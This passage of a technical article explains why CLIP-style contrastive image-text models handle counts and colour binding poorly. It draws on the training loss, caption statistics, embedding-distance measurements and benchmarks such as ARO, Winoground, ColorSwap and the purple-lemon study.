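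CLIP can make so many uninformative comparisons because each one takes very little computation. A batch takes 65,536 encodings, one for each image and each caption. A single matrix product then gives all 1.07 billion cosines, at 512 multiplications each. A joint scorer would need 1.07 billion passes through its whole network, about 16,000 times the number of encodings.

A joint scorer doesn't have to see every pair, however. Showing it each picture with the right caption and one wrong caption takes only 65,536 passes. But a randomly chosen wrong caption would usually be about something else, and would teach the scorer nothing about numbers. Someone therefore has to do the extra work of finding or writing a closer caption, such as "four dogs", and checking that it is false for the picture.

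Search systems often compromise by using the dual encoder to pick the best 100 pictures and the joint scorer to reorder them. This takes only 100 passes through the joint scorer, but it can't recover a picture that the dual encoder left out.

### Why an exact match gives no gradient

Training by gradients needs a quantity that changes slightly when the network's weights change slightly. A true-or-false result, such as whether a picture contains exactly three dogs, doesn't change that way. Suppose the right caption scores 0.270 and the wrong one 0.280. A step that raises the right score to 0.275 is progress, but the wrong caption still ranks first, so accuracy stays at zero. The slope of accuracy is zero everywhere except at a tie, where it is undefined.

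The contrastive loss replaces this step with a smooth curve. With only two captions and a logit scale of 100, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-100m})$, where $m$ is the margin:

| Margin | Right caption ranks first | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −0.010 | No | 1.31 |
| −0.005 | No | 0.97 |
| 0.005 | Yes | 0.47 |
| 0.010 | Yes | 0.31 |
| 0.050 | Yes | 0.01 |

The curve slopes on both sides of the tie, but lower loss no longer means more correct matches. Widening a margin from 0.005 to 0.010 lowers the loss by 0.16 without correcting any match, while moving another margin from −0.001 to 0.001 corrects an error but lowers the loss by only 0.10. A probability of 95% for "three dogs" means only that this caption scored well above the others in the batch, which may not have included any other number of dogs.

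Making the curve sharper doesn't solve the problem. Wang and Liu worked out that as the temperature approaches zero, the loss depends only on the nearest wrong match and vanishes once the right match ranks first. This loss rewards little more than a correct ranking, and a model they trained with it learned nothing useful. At the other extreme, pushing all wrong matches away equally gave clearly worse results than the ordinary loss, but became competitive when they kept only the nearest wrong matches. Their experiments used image datasets much smaller than CLIP's, so the best setting for captions may differ.

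### The score that minimises the loss

The best possible score follows from Bayes' theorem. For an image $x$, the batch contains one caption drawn from those that people write for this image, with probability $p(y\mid x)$. The other captions come from the whole collection, with probability $p(y)$. The chance that a particular candidate is the real one is proportional to $p(y\mid x)/p(y)$. CLIP's softmax reproduces these chances when

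$$s\,u\cdot v=\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}+\text{constant}$$

The logarithm, called the pointwise mutual information, measures how much more often a caption occurs with this image than in general. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) derived the ratio, and *OODBench* (2026) gives the argument for images and captions. With only the image-to-caption half of the loss, the constant could differ from image to image. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (2024) states that the symmetric loss leaves a single constant for all pairs.

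The loss doesn't determine that constant, so a single score doesn't give the probability that a caption is true, and scores are meaningful only when compared between captions. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) similarly points out that, when estimating mutual information, the learned ratio is correct only up to an unknown factor.

Those comparisons would include counts if CLIP reached the optimum. Suppose people describe 5% of pictures of three dogs as "three dogs" and 0.05% as "four dogs" by mistake, and both captions are equally common overall. The optimal scores then differ by $\log 100$, or 4.6, which is a cosine gap of 0.046 at a logit scale of 100. If people mentioned the number ten times less often but made mistakes in the same proportion, the optimal gap would be the same.

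The contrastive loss is averaged over all pairs, so a model gains less from learning a detail that few captions mention. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, searched the captions of LAION-2B, a public dataset used to train open versions of CLIP. They found counting words in 8.8% of captions, but after checking a sample by hand they estimated that only 1.7% state a count that the picture shows. The single word "black" appears in 3.2%. They argue that counts are rare because "six cats" takes more effort to write than "a group of cats" and tells most readers little more. This fits the finding that captions seldom state exact numbers above five.

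If each of those 1.7% of captions required a choice between ten equally likely numbers, perfect counting would lower the average loss by at most about 0.04, compared with a loss of 10.4 for a model that guesses at random. In practice the gain would be smaller, because other details usually identify the caption. Fifteen yes-or-no questions can single out one of 32,768 captions, and many of them can be about the animal, the setting or the style of the photograph. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) describes the underlying limit, which is that the loss can't capture more information than the logarithm of the number of candidates.

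If captions never mention a detail, two pictures that differ only in that detail are equally likely to receive any given caption, so their optimal scores for that caption are identical. More data with the same kind of captions would not train the image encoder to separate them.

Colour words, by contrast, are plentiful. In *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the average colour appears in 2.16% of captions in LAION-400M, a smaller collection, and the average object in 1.63%. But training probably lacks pairs of captions that attach the same colours to different objects. Without them, a model can do almost as well by recording which concepts appear as by recording which colour belongs to which object, just as models can still do well on retrieval when the words of the captions are shuffled.

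### What the image encoder cannot know

How often captions mention a detail also affects how much of its vector the image encoder devotes to it. The encoder produces the vector without access to the caption, which could read "dogs" or "three dogs". A picture contains far more than its caption mentions, which Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) call an information imbalance in *Two Effects, One Trigger*. They argue that the encoder does best by emphasising what captions usually include, which is mostly objects.

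Suppose "dogs" points in one direction, the number three points at right angles to it, and "three dogs" is an equal mixture of the two. If 5% of the captions for a picture include the number, the image vector with the highest average cosine similarity to the captions has a component of only 0.036 along the number direction. If half of them include it, the component is 0.38. This calculation leaves out the wrong captions, which would strengthen the number component whenever a twin appears.

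Even 0.036 would give "three dogs" a margin of 0.025 over "four dogs" if the two numbers were at right angles. If they were 10 degrees apart, as on the circle of ten numbers, the margin would be 0.0004. Rare mentions and close spacing together therefore shrink the margin more than either does alone.

Schrodi and colleagues tested their account on altered images of handwritten digits. They used the same images in every training run and always named the digit in the captions, but varied how many other attributes, such as colour and thickness, the captions included. As the captions became more complete, the bias towards objects shrank and accuracy rose.

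They also trained five models, choosing a different factor for each and mentioning it in every caption. Each model became biased towards its own factor. The bias depends on how likely a caption is to mention something that the picture shows. Overall word frequency doesn't explain it, since LAION-2B mentions attributes more often than objects.

More complete captions also narrowed the modality gap. When captions named every attribute, the gap closed even if it started large. On CC12M, a dataset of 12 million web images, models trained on half or a quarter of each caption had larger gaps than a model trained on full captions.

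Schrodi and colleagues link the gap to uncertainty. A model that can't tell which caption belongs to an image should spread its probabilities more evenly, and a gap has that effect. Suppose every image vector has a component $-a$ along some direction and every text vector has a component $a$. If $\hat u$ and $\hat v$ are the remaining parts, scaled to length one, the cosine is

$$-a^2+(1-a^2)\,\hat u\cdot\hat v$$

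The first term is the same for every pair, so the softmax ignores it. The factor $1-a^2$ shrinks the differences between scores, just as a lower logit scale would. Schrodi and colleagues checked this by training a model on full captions and then fine-tuning it on quarter captions. When they froze the temperature, the gap grew much more than when it was trainable, and the model reached a similar level of uncertainty. This is compatible with Mager and colleagues' explanation that the loss itself creates a gap at low temperatures, because a low temperature makes a model more confident than incomplete captions justify.

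The gap is therefore more likely a symptom of incomplete captions than a cause of wrong counts. A shift that is the same for every image doesn't move "four dogs" above "three dogs", although it does shrink the margin. Removing the gap after training didn't improve the models that Schrodi and colleagues tested. A weaker object bias also didn't predict better attribute recognition across the 98 models they compared. Models that were better at recognising objects were generally better at recognising attributes too.

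Cai and colleagues prove a stricter result for a simplified loss, which rewards matching pairs for being close and all vectors for being spread out. At its optimum, the vectors depend only on content that captions always state correctly, so they lose any detail that captions misstate even occasionally. The real contrastive loss is less sensitive to such mistakes, as the example with 1% mistakes showed, and Cai and colleagues note that the two losses need not have the same optimum.

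They also trained encoders with a real contrastive loss on photographs of simple objects. Classifiers could recover the attributes that the captions reliably stated, but did poorly on those the captions omitted or scrambled. But the scrambling replaced an attribute with a random value 90% of the time, which is much worse than an occasional miscount.

### Can an optimal text encoder be blind to swapped words?

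Everything so far suggests that ignoring word order raises the loss only slightly. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens*, make the stronger claim that it need not raise the loss at all. They present three theorems about text encoders that reach the optimum of the loss and still give a true caption and a false one the same vector.

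In their model of the data, a picture and its caption share some content. One function turns this content, plus details specific to the picture, into an image. Other functions turn the shared content into a caption, word by word. If all these functions are smooth and reversible, words are points in a continuous space, and there are infinitely many training pairs, the optimal encoders recover exactly the shared content.

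"A white cat and a black dog play" means the same as "a black dog and a white cat play", so a good encoder may give both captions the same vector. Under the theorem on swaps, some optimal encoder then also gives that vector to any reordering in which each word matches the word at the same position in one of the two captions, such as "a white dog and a black cat play".

The theorem on replacements works similarly. It starts with "a horse on the grass" and "the grass under a horse", then replaces "under" with "on" in the second to get the false caption "the grass on a horse". The theorem on additions concerns pairs like "flowers" and "no flowers". It proves little beyond its stated precondition, which is that the optimal encoder already gives both captions the same vector.

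The proof about swaps has a serious gap. It constructs the supposedly blind encoder by taking, for each position, all captions with the same word in that position, and then keeping only those that match in every position, which leaves only the original caption. The new encoder is therefore identical to the old one on every caption the model can generate, as Chen and colleagues state, so it can't be blind to a difference the old one detects.

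The proof brings in swapped captions in a later step, which makes a mistake in set algebra. In reduced form, the two captions are "white cat black dog" and "black dog white cat". Only these two match one of the pair in full, but 16 captions match one or the other at each position, including "white dog black cat". The proof treats the two sets as equal, so it assumes what it needs to show about the other 14.

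The outer-product code for colours and shapes is a counterexample to that step. It gives a correct caption the same vector whichever object is named first, and gives the caption with swapped colours an orthogonal vector.

A weaker claim does hold, and it doesn't need the analysis above. The loss depends only on captions that occur in training, so if a swapped caption never occurs, an encoder can give it any vector, including the correct caption's, without changing the loss. If the swapped caption does occur, with pictures of its own, confusing the two raises the loss. A tie between the two captions adds $\log 2$, or 0.69, whenever both are in the batch. At the illustrative rate of one batch in 300, that averages about 0.002 per image, so a blind encoder would be only slightly worse than optimal.

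Even with a sound proof, the theorem would apply only loosely to CLIP. Real words are discrete, and the number of dogs can't be recovered from a caption that reads "dogs". Chen and colleagues also analyse a simplified loss of the kind Cai and colleagues use. They connect it to the contrastive loss by assuming that matching pairs align perfectly, but CLIP's matching pairs have cosines of around 0.3. An earlier analysis, *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2023), makes the connection using squared distances and a temperature of 1, while CLIP uses cosines and a temperature of 0.01.

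The theorem would also be more relevant to binding than to plain counting. "Three dogs and four balls" can become "four dogs and three balls" because both numbers are in the original caption, but no harmless rewording of "three dogs" contains the word "four".

Chen and colleagues also looked for blind encoders in practice. They compared the vectors of true and altered captions using the A-distance, which measures how well a classifier can tell two sets apart. The values were between 0.98 and 1.06 without training on hard negatives, and between 1.84 and 1.91 with it. Chen and colleagues take the lower values as a sign of blindness. On the usual definition, though, the scale runs from 0, for a fully blind encoder, to 2, and a value of 1 means that the classifier is right about 75% of the time.

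## Measured distances between counts

Contrastive training puts little pressure on CLIP's encoders to separate "three" from "four", but the resulting distance between them has to be measured. Zhang and colleagues made one of the first direct measurements, using nine of OpenAI's CLIP models, five with convolutional image encoders and four with transformer ones.

### Number words and circles

Most of the 25 quantity words lay close to their neighbours, but those from "ten" to "thirteenth" were far from the rest. "Thirteenth" is an ordinal, so some of these distances may reflect grammar rather than number.

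Zhang and colleagues then compared each word with "fewer" and "more". Similarity to "more" did not rise with the number, and similarity to "fewer" did not fall, as they would on a proper number scale. "Zero" was the word most similar to both, and most models had a high point near "fifth" and a low point near "thirteenth" on both curves. The curves for all nine models rose and fell almost together, so the pattern probably comes from something the models share, such as the training data, rather than from chance effects in one training run.

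The test is harder than it looks because "fewer" and "more" don't name quantities; three, for example, is more than two and fewer than four. The two words also occur in similar sentences, so a number word whose embedding is similar to one will tend to be similar to the other. Subtracting one similarity from the other would remove this shared part, but Zhang and colleagues report the two separately. Their result shows that neither word's embedding points along a number scale in CLIP's text space, though some other direction might.

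Their pictures of randomly placed circles, whose vectors barely differed, showed no number scale either. In most models, the pictures' similarity to "fewer" and "more" stayed low and barely changed with the number of circles. In the two ViT-L models, the largest of the transformers, the scores differed clearly between pictures, but the scores for "fewer" and "more" again rose and fell together.

These measurements don't test whether CLIP scores "three dogs" higher than "four dogs" for a photograph of three dogs, because they used number words without nouns and circles without a surrounding scene.

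### Full captions

*Individuation in Neural Models with and without Visual Grounding* (Tikhonov, Bylinina and Yamshchikov, 2024) measured distances between the embeddings of whole phrases such as "3 apples" and "4 apples", using the numbers 2 to 10 and more than 28,000 nouns. In CLIP, close numbers had close vectors, and small numbers were further apart than large ones. The paper also tested two models trained only on text. FastText, which gives each word a fixed vector, put every pair of numbers far apart. SBERT, a sentence encoder, separated two from the other numbers but did not clearly separate three or four from nine or ten.

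CLIP's arrangement resembles human number sense, in which ten and fifteen are easier to tell apart than twenty and twenty-five, but it makes larger numbers hard to match exactly. Suppose the angle between two numbers depends on their ratio, unlike in the circle example, where all steps are equal. The step from nine to ten is then about a quarter of the step from two to three. For small angles, the gap in cosine shrinks with the square of the angle, so the gap between nine and ten would be only about a fifteenth as large as the gap between two and three.

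Tikhonov and colleagues normalised their distances, so their results show which numbers are closer together than others but not how close they are. Neither they nor Zhang and colleagues give the cosine between "three dogs" and "four dogs". In the nearest comparison, Garg and Shani measured a cosine of 0.943 after changing a colour in a caption and 0.992 after changing a spatial relation, such as "on" to "beneath". Changing a number in captions as long as theirs would probably also leave the cosine well above 0.9.

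Captions of unrelated photographs also have high cosines, so such values are less extreme than they sound. *Which Negatives Matter?* (2026) measured these cosines in Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP for long captions. Across four benchmarks, the average cosine was 0.84 to 0.88 between two different captions and 0.92 to 0.94 between a caption and its closest neighbour. If Garg and Shani's captions behave similarly, changing one colour moves a caption about as far as replacing it with the most similar caption of another photograph. In straight-line distance, two different captions are on average about 0.53 apart, while changing a colour moves a caption 0.34 and changing a relation moves it 0.13. This comparison is only a rough guide because it mixes two encoders and two kinds of caption.

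### Numbers in order

In *NumerosityVLM*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether text encoders keep numbers in order. They gave CLIP ViT-B/32 and six language models the sentence "The number is n" for every n from 1 to 100. For each model, they found the direction along which the 100 vectors varied most and compared the numbers' order along it with their true order. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.61 for CLIP. It averaged 0.92 for the language models used in the four multimodal systems that counted best. The comparison is not quite equivalent because all the vectors came from layer 12, which is the last layer of CLIP's text encoder but an intermediate layer of the larger language models.

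The direction of greatest variation need not be the one that best tracks number. In *Same Layout, Different Count*, Yue and Vance (2026) searched for a direction that tracks number better in the pooled CLIP vector used by the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They fitted a linear regression to captions with 23 number words and 64 kinds of object, leaving out one number word each time and then using the regression to place it. Compared with 50% for guessing, the regression put two captions about the same object in the right order 98% of the time for numbers from 2 to 8 and 89% of the time for numbers from 12 to 30.

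So the pooled vector encodes numbers in order, along a direction that accounts for only part of its variation. This is compatible with the erratic similarities to "fewer" and "more", since those words can point in other directions. But correct order doesn't guarantee exact matching, because a regression that always places thirty above twelve may still confuse twenty with twenty-five.

Encoders built for text search also have trouble with numbers, so images are not the only cause. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that in 19 of 24 text embedding models, the similarity between numbers followed their spelling more closely than their numerical distance. By spelling, 100 is closer to 10 than to 99. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025), 13 models averaged 54%, against 50% for guessing, on a retrieval test that depended on numerical details. They did best on decimals such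 as 0.5, at 62%, and no better than chance on four-digit numbers.

### Pictures in order

Photographs of crowds give a different result from the circles, which suggested that image vectors barely reflect number. In *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025) used three collections of crowd photographs showing between 9 and 12,865 people. For each collection, they fitted one direction in the image space that predicted the number of people. On new photographs, the order along this direction had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.89 with the true order in three CLIP models. Untrained encoders averaged between 0.12 and 0.22. A small non-linear network did only slightly better than the direction, so most of the available information about order was linear.

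A crowd of 5,000 differs from a crowd of 50 in density and texture, so CLIP's success in ranking crowds by size is little evidence that it can tell three dogs from four. Encoders trained on images alone ranked the crowds about as well, so captions were not necessary for learning the order.

The text vectors predicted the same order poorly. Sonthalia and colleagues tried 500 written prompts as directions for sorting the crowd photographs and reported correlations of 0.49 to 0.59. They also subtracted the vector of a prompt for one extreme from that of a prompt for the other, a step missing from the "fewer" and "more" test. For crowds, this gave lower correlations, from 0.24 to 0.54. Picture and caption vectors can therefore each be in order and still match badly if the two orders run in different directions.

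Dates show the same mismatch. CLIP's image vectors ranked colour photographs from five decades by age with a correlation of 0.77 to 0.82. *Teach CLIP to Develop a Number Sense for Ordinal Regression* (Du, Zhai and colleagues, 2024) reports that CLIP named the right decade for only 26% of historical photographs, compared with 20% for guessing among five decades. Because captions rarely state exact numbers, the paper's method starts from common descriptions, such as "teenager" for an age range, before estimating a number.

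Comparable distance measurements seem to be missing for newer dual encoders such as Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder. The closest recent evidence comes from systems that pass an image encoder's output to a language model. Fu and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read the number of coloured dots in a picture from the image encoder's output. This worked for the encoders of systems that count well and of systems that count badly, including CLIP's encoder. The embeddings of two pictures can be close together and still differ in a consistent way that a classifier can learn to use.

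CLIP's match score makes much less use of it. When Fu and colleagues asked CLIP to choose among 12 possible counts, it was right 20% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Their pictures were unusually hard for CLIP because most showed objects 50 pixels wide on a 1,024-pixel canvas. When the picture is shrunk to CLIP's 224-pixel input, these objects are about 11 pixels wide, a third of the width of one patch. When pictures with fewer objects showed larger ones, the average accuracy of the three weakest models, including CLIP, rose from 20% to 32%. Object size then also indicated the number, so better visibility may not explain the whole gain.

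Newer image encoders don't always represent the count in a form that a dot product can use. In *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting* (2025), a simple classifier got 51% of counts right from the output of the image encoder in PaliGemma 2, a Google model, but up to 99% after the language decoder had processed that output. The encoder's output evidently contained the count, but a linear readout couldn't fully recover it. Cosine similarity with a caption is also a linear readout of the image vector.

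### A counting direction

A separate team, Zhang, Chen and Lee (2023), in *Zero-shot Improvement of Object Counting with CLIP*, tried to strengthen the number in CLIP's text vectors without any training. Let $v$ be the vector of "dogs" and $v_3$ that of "three dogs". The counting direction for three is

$$\Delta_3=(v_3-v)-\frac{(v_3-v)\cdot v}{v\cdot v}\,v$$

The first bracket is what the number adds to the caption. The second term removes any part of that addition that still points along "dogs". To improve "three lions", the method removes from $\Delta_3$ any part that points along "lions", then adds the rest to the vector of "three lions". It does the same for the other numbers and picks the edited caption with the highest cosine.

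They tested the method on photographs of two to five objects of nine kinds, including cats and boats. Random guessing would give 25% accuracy. They took the counting directions from dogs and cats, because CLIP counted those most accurately.

| CLIP model | Original captions | With direction from dogs | With direction from cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 46.9% | 52.4% | 49.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 50.3% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
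| ViT-L/14 | 60.9% | 64.3% | 64.4% |

Some objects improved far more than the average. The direction from dogs raised ViT-L/14's accuracy on goats from 44.8% to 72.3% but lowered its accuracy on boats from 54.5% to 52.3%. The test's 3,960 images were 360 photographs and ten altered copies of each, such as rotated or brightened ones. With only 40 distinct photographs per object, a change of two or three points doesn't mean much. Zhang, Chen and Lee also used results on the same photographs to choose dogs and cats as references.

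On CountBench, a set of captioned web images from *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023), the results were mixed. For counts from two to five, the direction from dogs raised ViT-B/32 from 45.6% to 63.1% but lowered ViT-B/16 from 56.9% to 54.7%. For counts up to ten, ViT-B/32 rose only from 21.0% to 22.6%. Zhang, Chen and Lee state that the method doesn't work well for images with more than five objects.

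The transfer from dogs to goats still suggests that "three" adds something similar to the vectors of different nouns, and that this addition affects the match scores for pictures of different animals. CLIP therefore has some general information about small numbers, but this information has too little weight in the match score. But a direction shared by all nouns, like the circle of numbers, doesn't bind a number to its object.

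### When small gaps matter

Close vectors may simply reflect close meanings, and they do harm only if a wrong caption scores highest. In the test by Zhang, Chen and Lee, this happened for 39% of the images even with ViT-L/14, although there were only four numbers to choose from.

Fu and colleagues found that the weaker models, CLIP among them, tended to repeat a few answers whatever the true count. This looks like a fixed preference for certain number words. A preference worth 0.01 in cosine hardly matters when the margin is 0.1, but it decides the match when the margin is 0.004. Margins this small may also be lost in noise, meaning variation between pictures that has nothing to do with the count. That would fit the weaker results for larger numbers, whose captions lie closer together, but noise alone should scatter the wrong answers around the right one.

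The dog photographs help separate the two causes. Adding the dogs' own counting direction to captions about dogs adds no new information and only doubles the part of the vector that comes from the number. Suppose "two dogs" scores 0.010 higher than "three dogs" on every picture because it lies closer to plain "dogs", while the number part gives the right caption an advantage of 0.006. CLIP then picks "two dogs" for every picture of three. Doubling the number part raises that advantage to 0.012, so CLIP picks "three dogs" instead. Noise along the counting direction would also double, so the edit helps mainly against fixed preferences.

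This doubling raised ViT-B/32's accuracy on dogs from 58.9% to 73.0%, so a fixed preference probably caused many of its errors. It changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14. Those models still chose the wrong number for about a quarter of the dog images, which suggests noise or a mismatch between picture and caption directions like the one in the crowd photographs.

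## Matching tests with swapped and unusual colours

The usual matching test gives a model one picture and two captions, one true and one false, such as "a red cube and a blue ball" and "a blue cube and a red ball". The model's choice is the caption with the higher cosine similarity to the picture. Random guessing is right 50% of the time.

A bag of concepts is enough to reject a caption that names a colour absent from the picture, such as "a green cube and a blue ball" for a picture of a red cube and a blue ball. It isn't enough to reject "a blue cube and a red ball", which swaps two colours that are both present. A model can therefore score poorly on swapped colours even if it recognises red and blue.

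### Swapped captions for photographs

*When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), a benchmark with more than 50,000 cases. Its attribute test has 28,748 cases, made from a large collection of annotated photographs. The researchers picked pairs of objects that each filled at least a quarter of the photograph's width and height, cropped the photograph around them, and filled in a caption template twice, swapping the attributes the second time. One pair is "the black jacket and the blue sky" and "the blue jacket and the black sky". Other pairs swap attributes such as "open" and "white", so the test isn't only about colour.

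CLIP chose the true caption in 62% of cases. BLIP, a model that can also process a picture and its caption together, chose it in 88%.

CLIP's good results in image search need explaining if it is this poor at binding. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested search on 5,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes, after scrambling the captions. In one version they shuffled only the nouns and adjectives, turning "remarkable scene with a blue ball behind a green chair" into "green ball with a remarkable chair behind a blue scene".

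| Captions | Right photograph ranked first | Right caption ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.1% | 50.3% |
| Nouns and adjectives shuffled | 24.4% | 42.0% |
| All words shuffled | 20.5% | 34.1% |

CLIP lost about a third of its correct matches when all the words were shuffled, which is more than the "marginal" loss Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe. Some of that loss may come from the shuffled text being unlike anything in CLIP's training data. CLIP still found the right photograph among 5,000 candidates 20.5% of the time, about a thousand times more often than by guessing. Most of the information search needs is in the words themselves, which fits the earlier estimate that ignoring word order raises the contrastive loss only slightly.

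### Two pictures and two captions

A stricter test uses two pictures and two captions that contain the same words. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) defines three scores for this test. An example counts towards the text score if each picture scores higher with its own caption than with the other one. It counts towards the image score if each caption scores higher with its own picture than with the other one, and towards the group score if it meets both conditions.

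A model that assigns scores at random passes the text test 25% of the time, and likewise the image test, because each requires getting two independent comparisons right. To pass the group test, both matching pairs must outscore both mismatched pairs. There are six possibilities for which two of the four pairs score highest, and only one is correct, so the chance of passing is 16.7%.

Real models can score below chance without having learned to prefer the wrong pairings. Suppose the first picture has a cosine of 0.31 with its own caption and 0.30 with the other, while the second has 0.27 with its own and 0.26 with the other. Each picture scores 0.01 higher with the right caption. But the second caption scores 0.30 with the first picture and only 0.27 with its own, so the model fails both the image and group tests. The first picture scores higher with both captions, perhaps because it is clearer,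 and this difference outweighs the small signal about binding.

Winoground has 400 examples, which four experts wrote by hand and matched with stock photographs. The examples cover much more than colour. One pair swaps the numbers in "there are three people and two windows" to give "there are two people and three windows". CLIP had a text score of 30.8%, an image score of 10.5% and a group score of 8.0%. Crowd workers had a group score of 85.5%.

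The result is weak evidence of a problem specific to dual encoders, because every joint scorer that Thrush and colleagues tested also had a group score below chance. Many examples are also hard for reasons other than binding. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the examples needed complex reasoning and 12.5% contained unusual text.

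Burapacheep, Gaur and colleagues (2024), in *ColorSwap*, kept the scoring but restricted the captions to swapped colours, such as "someone holding a yellow umbrella wearing a white dress". Image generators drew the pictures, and people chose those that matched their captions. Of the 1,000 examples, 300 were reserved for testing:

| Model | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
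| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| CLIP | 35.7% | 14.7% | 11.7% |
| SigLIP | 61.7% | 37.0% | 30.3% |
| FLAVA, separate embeddings | 35.3% | 25.0% | 15.7% |
| FLAVA, joint scorer | 36.3% | 18.7% | 10.3% |
| BLIP, separate embeddings | 75.7% | 56.0% | 51.0% |
| BLIP, joint scorer | 94.7% | 89.0% | 87.3% |

SigLIP is a dual encoder from Google, trained with a sigmoid loss instead of CLIP's softmax. FLAVA, like BLIP, can score a match jointly or by comparing separate embeddings. BLIP's joint scorer did best, but FLAVA's did worse than its own embeddings, so processing the picture and caption together doesn't guarantee binding. BLIP's separate embeddings had more than four times CLIP's group score with the same kind of match score, so the form of the score can't be the whole reason for CLIP's result. BLIP was also trained to judge pairs jointly and write captions, which may have improved its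 embeddings.

Fine-tuning CLIP on 1,400 image-caption pairs from ColorSwap raised its group score on the test examples to 63.0%. Those examples came from the same process as the training examples, and the improvement didn't carry over to Winoground, where CLIP's group score fell from 9.0% to 6.3%.

### Seeing both colours, losing the owner

Simple rendered shapes let researchers test recognition and binding with the same colours and objects. In *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, Lewis, Nayak and colleagues (2022) first showed CLIP a single cube, sphere or cylinder in one of eight colours and gave it five descriptions to choose from. CLIP chose correctly 92% to 98% of the time, depending on which combinations of colour and shape they tested.

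They then put two objects in the picture. For a red cube and a yellow sphere, the choices were "red cube", "red sphere", "yellow cube" and two randomly drawn combinations. Accuracy fell to 27% and 31% on two sets of combinations and to 7% on a third. Guessing among the five choices would give 20%.

A model that treated images and descriptions as pure bags of concepts would score about 33% here, because it could reject descriptions that name something absent, such as "blue sphere", but would have to guess between "red cube", "red sphere" and "yellow cube". CLIP's errors fit this account well. On the set where it scored 31%, 53% of the errors had only the colour wrong, 45% had only the shape wrong, and fewer than 2% had both wrong. On the set where it scored 7%, the right answer was always a brown cube or a green cylinder, so CLIP probably has a standing preference for other combinations.

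Fine-tuning didn't help here. CLIP scored 87% on the combinations it trained on but 0.3% on new ones. The training set had only 14 right answers, so the model may have learned to favour those 14 phrases whatever the picture showed. ColorSwap's training captions were far more varied, which could explain why fine-tuning on them generalised better.

Lewis and colleagues think results might differ with more realistic pictures. However, CLIP did only somewhat better on ARO's photographs than on the synthetic CLEVR and PUG scenes, where Koishigarina and colleagues found that it performed near chance.

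### Purple lemons

Ordinary objects have typical colours, which can turn guessing into a consistent error. In *When are Lemons Purple?*, Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022) made 494 pictures, each with photographs of two different fruits or vegetables side by side. They completed the sentence "In this picture, the color of the lemon is" with each of five colours and took the highest-scoring version as CLIP's answer.

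When the picture contained one object, CLIP gave the right colour 93% of the time. With two objects, it was right 1.1% of the time and gave the other object's colour 93.2% of the time. For example, it labelled a lemon purple when the lemon was next to an eggplant. Yamada and colleagues call this concept association bias. Their explanation is that the word "lemon" already accounts for both the lemon and its yellow colour, which leaves the eggplant unexplained, and "purple" is the colour word that best matches the eggplant.

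A bag of concepts produces this error. Let "lemon", "eggplant", "yellow" and "purple" be vectors of length one. Each object has a cosine of 0.5 with its typical colour, and all other pairs are at right angles. The picture's vector is the sum of all four. "Lemon" plus "yellow" and "lemon" plus "purple" both have a dot product of 3 with that sum. Because "yellow" overlaps with "lemon", "lemon" plus "yellow" has length $\sqrt{3}$, while "lemon" plus "purple" has length $\sqrt{2}$. Scaling both to length one therefore reduces the dot product more for the yellow lemon. Its cosine with the picture is 0.71, compared with 0.87 for the purple lemon.

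If the lemon is red and the eggplant green, neither colour is associated with either object, and the same calculation gives 0.71 for both "red lemon" and "green lemon". Yamada and colleagues tested this case with generated pictures of unusually coloured fruit and vegetables. CLIP gave the colour of the object in question 43.6% of the time and the colour of the other object 51.7% of the time. Its answer was almost always a colour in the picture, so it had little trouble recognising the colours.

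The bias also affects CLIP's answers about everyday photographs. Yamada and colleagues inspected 100 of CLIP's wrong answers to colour questions from a standard set and attributed about half to the bias. In one picture, CLIP labelled a banana near black-and-white portraits as black.

Joint scoring doesn't remove the bias. BLIP's joint scorer gave the right colour for only 12.3% of the two-object pictures, although it did very well on ColorSwap. ColorSwap's captions mention both coloured objects, so a wrong colour word can't match an object the caption leaves out. This probably explains much of the difference. OFA, which writes its answer and had no contrastive training, was right 85.5% of the time.

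A model can also score well on naturally coloured fruit by associating lemons with yellow. Yamada and colleagues put a small transformer on top of frozen CLIP, so that image and text could interact, and trained it on questions about photographs. Accuracy with natural colours rose from 1.1% to 35.2%. With unnatural colours it fell from 43.6% to 21.6%, and the new model mostly named colours that weren't in the picture.

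### Captions that give themselves away

A more general problem with these tests is that prior knowledge can be enough to reject a false caption. One of ARO's false captions is "the black floor and the wood bag", and anyone can tell without seeing the picture that this is less likely than "the wood floor and the black bag".

In *The Role of Linguistic Priors in Measuring Compositional Generalization of Vision-Language Models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) measured how much this helps. They gave only the captions to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and counted the caption it gave the higher probability as its answer. GPT-2 was right on 76.6% of ARO's attribute cases, compared with 61.4% for CLIP. An average of three larger language models reached 84.5%.

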